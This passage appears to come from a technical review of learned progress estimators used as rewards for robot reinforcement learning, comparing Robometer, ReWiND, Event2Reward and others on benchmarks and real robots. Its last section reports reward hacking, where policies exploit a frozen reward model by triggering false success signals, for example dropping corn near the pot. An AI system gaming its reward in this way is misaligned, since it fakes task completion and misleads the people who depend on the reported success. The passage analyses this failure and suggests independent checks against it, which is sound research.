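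The gap between Flora-Rewarder and GPT-6 Astra also narrows when suboptimal steps and failures count as one category of bad actions, with F1 scores of 0.477 and 0.448 respectively. GPT-6 Astra evidently detects many of the bad steps but rates them as less severe. In one example, both models describe a falling component, but only Flora-Rewarder labels it a failure. The test favours Flora-Rewarder because it had trained on human labels of this kind, while the general models had only a description of the categories.

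These labels can't replace a progress estimate because they grade how well the robot is acting, and a later recovery doesn't change the grade of an earlier mistake. They are also made in hindsight, since later frames can reveal that a step was a failure, so they suit cleaning recorded data better than providing live rewards. In RRM-Bench-1K, Liang and colleagues used a different output of the same model, its grade for the attempt so far, so the 53.3% recall for these labels and the 47.2% recall in that benchmark measure different things.

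### Hesitations and retries

RRM-Bench-1K's direction test leaves out every interval in which the task state stays the same. An estimate could therefore rise steadily while a robot hovers over a cup without changing the estimator's F1 score for falling progress, so testing for stalls needs another measure.

Wang and colleagues tested their World Value Model on Suboptimal-Value-Bench, a benchmark of 800 suboptimal recordings. It covers 15 tasks and several types of robot, and has separate measures for hesitations and retries. People labelled progress in each recording frame by frame.

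Wang and colleagues' model has a root-mean-square error of 0.04 to 0.07 on hesitations, depending on the robot. Its VOC is 0.75 to 0.79 on retries, compared with 0.92 to 0.99 on expert demonstrations. The lower retry scores suggest that these segments are harder, but their meaning depends on what VOC compares the estimates with. A correct fall in the estimate raises the score if the reference is the human labels, but lowers it if the reference is elapsed time, as in the cup example.

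The hesitation error also needs a control, because even a clock accumulates little error during a short stall. Suppose a 20-second video contains a three-second stall, and the clock is right when the stall begins. By the end of the stall, it is 0.15 too high. Its root-mean-square error over the stall is 0.15/√3, or about 0.09, not far above the model's 0.07. A ten-second stall in a video of the same length would raise the clock's error to about 0.29, so longer stalls separate the two much more clearly.

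## What the negatives do for policy learning

An estimator that scores better on recorded videos doesn't necessarily train a better robot. To measure what negatives contribute, a researcher has to train the same policy with two estimators that differ only in their negatives. Robometer and Event2Reward each include a comparison close to this. ReWiND has impressive policy results but no such comparison.

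### Gains from whole systems

Zhang and colleagues tested ReWiND on eight Meta-World tasks that were new to both the estimator and the policy. They pre-trained the policy on 20 other tasks, then let it practise each new task for 100,000 steps, with three runs per task. With ReWiND's rewards, the policy reached a success rate of 79% (an interquartile mean, which leaves out the best and worst quarters of the results). It reached about 40% with rewards from the Video-Language Critic and stayed near zero with only a bonus for success.

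On a low-cost two-armed robot, an hour of practice with ReWiND raised average success across five tasks from 12% to 68%. With the Video-Language Critic, success rose from 8% to 10%.

Neither result shows what rewinding contributed, because ReWiND also had about 356,000 extra trajectories, reworded instructions and a different network. Zhang and colleagues tested a version without rewinding only on recorded videos. Neither the paper nor its appendix includes a policy trained with that version's rewards.

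The real-robot results for Robometer have a similar limitation. Liang and colleagues used it to improve a general robot policy called π₀ over about 40 minutes of practice, and compared it with the smaller RoboReward model:

| Task | Before practice | With RoboReward | With Robometer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take a bowl from a dish rack and put it on the table | 20% | 55% | 85% |
| Put corn in a pot, then put the lid on | 20% | 20% | 70% |

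Robometer also helped when a policy learned from a fixed set of recordings, without practice. On two tasks where the recordings mixed expert and failed attempts, the policy's success rate was on average 2.4 times that achieved with the best alternative. Liang and colleagues also used Robometer to pick training clips from unlabelled recordings. Policies trained on those clips succeeded 4.5 times as often as policies trained on clips picked with the best alternative.

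Each success rate comes from 20 trials. RoboReward was also trained on negatives, including cut videos and changed instructions, so one recipe with negatives beat another, and the comparison doesn't show how either would have done without them.

### Adding failed attempts in two simulated tasks

Liang and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of the negatives in a simulated experiment. They used the three LIBERO versions of Robometer described earlier (progress labels only, preferences added, and failed attempts added as well) to reward policies that learned from scratch to close a drawer or a microwave. Both tasks came from the LIBERO-90 set, and the estimators hadn't trained on them. Each combination of version and task was run with five random seeds.

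They chose these tasks to compare learning speed, since a policy rewarded only for success eventually reaches nearly 100% success on both. Policies learned fastest on both tasks with the version trained on failures, needing between a quarter and a half as much practice as with the success reward alone.

That figure compares the full estimator with no estimator, so it overstates what the failures added. Liang and colleagues show the other versions only as learning curves, without a numerical summary. Adding the failures also roughly doubled the training set, and no control added the same number of successes instead.

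The test may also have been easier because the training failures were demonstrations with random noise added. A policy that starts from scratch moves almost randomly at first, so its early mistakes probably resemble those failures more than a capable policy's mistakes would.

### Changing the labels but keeping the data

The best evidence comes from Nie and colleagues, who trained policies with the estimator versions described earlier, including those with order labels that rank the scene after a setback below the scene before it. The versions with preferences and those with order labels used the same 2,559 extra attempts, of which 1,720 were failures and the rest were successes that included a stall or setback.

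The policies learned four tasks from LIBERO-10, a set of longer tasks such as putting a mug in a microwave and closing the door. A general robot policy, π₀.₅, proposed the actions and stayed fixed, while a small network learned to correct them. Each task had five runs of 1.2 million steps each.

The main measure is the normalised area under the success curve, which is the average success rate over the whole training period. Learning early and reaching a high final success rate both raise it. The ± figures are standard deviations across the five runs.

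| Labels in the additional training | Average success during training | Success at the last test |
|---|---|---|
| No estimator, success reward only | 14.9% ± 8.1 | 27.1% ± 24.4 |
| Time labels | 19.6% ± 10.1 | 46.1% ± 15.2 |
| Time labels and preferences | 19.4% ± 14.3 | 46.9% ± 30.5 |
| Order labels only | 8.3% ± 7.9 | 17.9% ± 14.6 |
| Time labels and order labels | 36.7% ± 7.8 | 74.7% ± 14.2 |
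| Same data as the row above, order loss switched off | 19.1% ± 7.6 | 53.0% ± 14.8 |

The last two rows are the cleanest comparison. Switching on the order loss nearly doubled average success, from 19.1% to 36.7%. The gap is about 3.6 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to luck in the policy runs. Average success also rose on each of the four tasks.

The gain is surprisingly large, given that the order loss only raised the share of comparisons in which the estimate correctly fell after a setback from 45% to 54%. One possible explanation is that a policy repeats the same kinds of mistake thousands of times, so even a small bias in the right direction adds up. The order loss also trains the estimator on stalls and recoveries, which the 54% figure doesn't measure.

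Average success during training was 19.6% with time labels alone and 14.9% with the success reward, which is not a clear improvement given the large spreads. The estimator trained only on order labels did worse than no estimator, though this difference could also be chance. Its outputs had collapsed to a range of about 0.002, so it could hardly have helped or harmed the policy.

One important gap in this experiment is that Nie and colleagues trained only one estimator of each kind. The spreads therefore measure how much the policy runs varied, but not how much the results would change with retrained estimators.

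The second gap is the lack of rewound clips. Nie and colleagues kept every training clip for these versions in its original order, so the experiment doesn't show whether event labels work better than rewinding, or whether adding them to rewinding helps. They also tested the public version of Robometer, which had trained on rewound clips, and it averaged 20.8%. But it differs from the other versions in too many ways to isolate the effect of rewinding. A version trained on time labels and rewound clips would be very useful, and easy to add because rewound clips need no annotation.

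### Paying for the level of progress or for the change

How much an estimator's mistakes matter depends on the formula that turns its estimates into rewards. The three systems use different ones:

- **ReWiND** pays the estimate itself at every step, plus a bonus for success of 200 in simulation or 125 on the real robot.
- **Robometer**, in the real-robot practice runs with a single stage, pays the estimate minus 1 at every step, and the full estimate at the step where it detects success.
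- **Event2Reward** uses reward shaping, which pays the discounted change in the estimate, plus 1 for success.

Suppose a robot holds a cup above a shelf at an estimated progress of 0.6, with 50 steps left. It can wait, or it can try to place the cup. If it succeeds, the attempt ends. If it fails, the cup falls and the estimate drops to 0 for the remaining steps. Except for the small shaping cost of waiting, these figures ignore discounting:

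| Formula | Reward for waiting 50 steps | Chance of success needed to make trying worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| ReWiND, simulation | 50 × 0.6 = 30 | 15% |
| Robometer, real robot | 50 × (0.6 − 1) = −20 | 59% |
| Event2Reward, γ = 0.998 | About −0.06 | Any chance above 0 |

Under ReWiND's formula, the robot gives up 30 in reward by trying, so a bonus of 200 makes the attempt worthwhile only if it works more than 15% of the time. Robometer's formula penalizes waiting, but it penalizes waiting beside a fallen cup more. Under either formula, a beginner that succeeds once in ten tries would get more reward by hovering than by trying.

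Shaping avoids this problem because Nie and colleagues set progress to zero when an attempt ends. The robot earns 0.6 for lifting the cup and loses 0.6 at the end, whether it waits or drops the cup. If it succeeds, it also gets the reward of 1. A wrong estimate can therefore change when the robot receives reward, but not how much it receives in total.

A missed setback also causes more reward error when the reward at each step is the estimated level of progress than when shaping is used. If the cup falls and the correct estimate is 0.3, an estimator that stays at 0.6 makes the reward 0.3 too high at every step, which adds up to 15 over 50 steps. With shaping, the reward is 0.3 too high once, and that excess is subtracted at the end.

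Shaping has its own weakness because it depends on small differences between estimates. In a 300-step task with a reward after every five steps, steady progress raises the estimate by only about 0.017 between rewards. An error of 0.02 in one estimate can turn a reward for useful work into a penalty. The same error has little effect if the reward is the estimate itself, so that an estimate of 0.6 gives a reward of 0.6.

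### Why the two studies disagree about preferences

Robometer reports that training on preferences helps, while Nie and colleagues found no benefit for policy learning. Their model did learn to pick the success over the failure, doing so 95% of the time on new attempts and 98% of the time on the four tasks used for policy learning. But the model makes those choices with one output, and the policy's reward comes from another, the progress estimate.

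The experiments differ in several ways that could explain the disagreement:

| | Robometer | Event2Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Closing a drawer, closing a microwave | Four longer tasks from LIBERO-10 |
| Starting policy | Untrained | π₀.₅ with learned corrections |
| Estimator's experience of the tasks | None | Attempts at the same tasks |
| Worse videos in the preference pairs | Rewound clips, other tasks and, in the full version, noisy failures | A policy's failed attempts |
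| Reward formula | Not stated for these runs | Shaping |

The preference pairs are probably the most important difference. Robometer's rewound clips also have falling progress targets, so they train the progress estimate directly. The preference version in the Event2Reward study had labels only for whether each attempt succeeded. It had to infer from those labels when each failed attempt went wrong, and its training didn't require the progress estimate to fall at that moment.

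The reward formula could add to this effect. Suppose preference training lowers every estimate in a failed attempt by 0.3. A formula that rewards the level of the estimate then gives the robot 0.3 less at every step, which is a strong signal to behave differently. Shaping rewards the change in the estimate from one step to the next, which stays almost the same, so the correction barely affects the reward. If Liang and colleagues rewarded the level in the LIBERO-90 runs, as they did on the real robot, preference training had a much better chance of helping.

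The tasks matter too. A robot closing a drawer has nothing to drop and usually fails by leaving the drawer open, so learning to tell successes from failures is almost the same as learning to measure progress. In a task with several objects, a failed attempt can contain a lot of useful work before the mistake. A policy built on π₀.₅ also moves sensibly from the start, so it has less to gain from an estimator that only recognises hopeless attempts.

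The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because the results with preferences in the Event2Reward study varied so much between runs that a real gain of ten points could have gone undetected. Training both kinds of estimator on the same tasks, and using each with both formulas, would settle most of these questions.

### Forty tasks, and two suites where Robometer did worse than no estimator

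Nie and colleagues also compared complete systems on 40 LIBERO tasks in four suites. They trained Event2Reward and Robometer on the same 200 attempts per suite, which included failures and imperfect successes. Robo-Dopamine received one demonstration per task, as its developers recommend. The policies with an estimator learned through reward shaping, while the success-only policies received only the success reward. Each reward had five runs per task.

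| Reward | Spatial | Object | Goal | LIBERO-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success only | 36.8% ± 6.8 | 47.4% ± 3.1 | 66.4% ± 3.4 | 26.8% ± 8.8 |
| Robo-Dopamine | 36.7% ± 4.8 | 57.6% ± 6.1 | 64.0% ± 3.9 | 31.7% ± 4.9 |
| Robometer | 34.0% ± 5.0 | 60.6% ± 6.5 | 56.4% ± 5.7 | 40.9% ± 19.0 |
| Event2Reward | 46.9% ± 6.9 | 72.2% ± 3.0 | 76.3% ± 3.6 | 54.6% ± 8.7 |

Event2Reward beat the success reward by an average of 18.2 points and the best alternative in each suite by 10 to 14. On the Goal suite, its policies reached an average success rate of 60% after about 133,000 steps, compared with 162,000 for the success reward. Robometer's policies hadn't reached that level after 200,000 steps.

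Robometer did worse than the success reward on two suites. The difference on Spatial is small enough to be chance, but the ten-point deficit on Goal probably isn't. Shaping can't change which policy is best, but it evidently can slow learning enough to leave the policy worse when training stops.

This result shows that training on negatives doesn't guarantee a helpful reward, since Robometer had trained on rewound clips, wrong-task videos and many real failures, and then on failures from the test suites. The reward formula may partly explain the problem. Robometer estimates progress from up to eight frames spread over the attempt so far, and the selected frames change as the attempt gets longer. Even small jumps between estimates could outweigh the real change in progress over five steps. Nie and colleagues don't test this explanation.

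The comparison between Event2Reward and Robometer also doesn't isolate the effect of the event labels. Event2Reward uses a newer backbone, takes an image of the goal as input and has different pretraining, including about 15,500 hours of private human videos.

### What the large event dataset added

Event2Reward learns from events twice. It first trains on a broad collection of about 67,000 attempts by many robots, then on a small number of attempts at the target tasks. Nie and colleagues tested the first stage by leaving it out and rewarding policies on the ten Object tasks:

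| Attempts at each target task | Practice steps | Without the broad stage | With it | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 200,000 | 70.1% ± 9.5 | 72.2% ± 3.0 | 2.0 points |
| 4 | 200,000 | 64.5% ± 7.2 | 67.0% ± 5.5 | 2.6 points |
| 20 | 300,000 | 80.2% ± 0.6 | 84.6% ± 1.3 | 4.4 points |
| 4 | 300,000 | 77.7% ± 9.1 | 83.9% ± 2.1 | 6.2 points |

After 200,000 steps of practice, the length chosen for the main comparison, the gains of 2.0 and 2.6 points are well within the spread between runs. Average success over the training period rose by 3.4 and 4.1 points, but both 95% intervals include zero.

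The benefit looks clearer with more practice. The 4.4-point gain is large compared with the spread in that row. The 6.2-point gain is less reliable, because two of the ten tasks account for almost all of it. The broad stage also added 10,000 training updates, which may explain some of the benefit.

A developer with a limited budget should probably start with attempts at the target task. Event2Reward reached 64.5% after 200,000 steps even without the broad stage and with four attempts per task. Robometer reached 60.6% with 20 attempts per task, and the success reward alone reached 47.4%. However, both versions of Event2Reward learned from event labels on the target tasks, so this ablation doesn't measure how much those labels contributed.

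### Thirty minutes on a real robot

Nie and colleagues then trained policies on six real-robot tasks. Three required precise insertion, such as pushing a memory module into a slot with about 2 mm of tolerance. The others were stacking bowls, pressing buttons in order and putting vegetables on a plate.

The vegetables were a cabbage, an ear of corn and a pepper, and all three had to stay on the plate after the gripper let go.

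For each task, Event2Reward and Robometer trained on the same five clean successes and five imperfect attempts. Nie and colleagues then trained three policies per task with each reward, giving each policy 30 minutes to learn, including resets, and tested every policy 20 times.

| Tasks | Success reward only | Robometer | Event2Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three insertion tasks | 23.3% | 37.8% | 60.0% |
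| Three manipulation tasks | 66.7% | 81.7% | 90.0% |

Event2Reward had the highest average on five tasks and tied with Robometer on stacking bowls. In a separate test on plug insertion, it took 15 minutes to reach ten successes in a row, compared with about 45 minutes for the success reward, but each was run only once.

The insertion result is large enough to matter in practice. But Nie and colleagues didn't train a real-robot version without event labels, so these results support the system as a whole. The evidence for the labels themselves comes only from the four simulated tasks.

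### Policies that exploit a frozen estimator

In all of these experiments, the estimator stays fixed while the policy learns. An estimator's mistake on a recorded video affects one score, but if it mistakenly rewards a behavior during learning, the policy will tend to repeat that behavior.

Liang and colleagues also used the reward model to detect success in their bowl task. RoboReward signaled success 51 times, and 45 of those signals were wrong. It often gave the maximum score when the robot moved the wrong object. Robometer signaled success 18 times, all correctly.

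The formula gave the policy an especially strong incentive to trigger these errors. Every step without success had a reward of at most 0, and an attempt could last 240 steps, so a false success at step 100 spared the robot up to 140 steps of negative reward. In the corn task, RoboReward often gave the maximum score when the corn landed near the pot, which moved the robot on to the next stage. After training, the policy often dropped the corn elsewhere in the dish rack.

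Success in the bowl task still rose from 20% to 55% with RoboReward, so a rising success rate doesn't rule out exploitation. In their survey, Liang and colleagues similarly report that task success and wrong-object failures could both increase in CriticHack, a study of policies trained against a frozen learned reward.

A policy can succeed more often after training and also move the wrong object more often, because at first it often does nothing useful. Suppose that out of 100 attempts, a policy initially succeeds in 20, moves the wrong object in 10 and achieves nothing in 70. After training, the numbers might be 50, 35 and 15. A developer who tracked only success would miss the increase in wrong-object errors.

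The real-robot study by Tian and colleagues suggests that policies will find many reward errors to exploit. According to the survey, the learned reward models they tested gave too much reward to unsafe behaviour and to behaviour that only superficially resembled the task, which human evaluators rejected. Spilling nuts beside a plate looks much like pouring them onto it, and rewarding both gives a policy little training signal to distinguish them.

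An independent check on success limits the harm from mistaken progress estimates. In the ReWiND and Event2Reward experiments, the simulator or a person decided whether the robot had finished, so a mistaken estimate could not trigger the success reward. Without such a check, a developer can regularly review the attempts the estimator scores highest. Any failures among them are the negatives the current policy is most likely to exploit.
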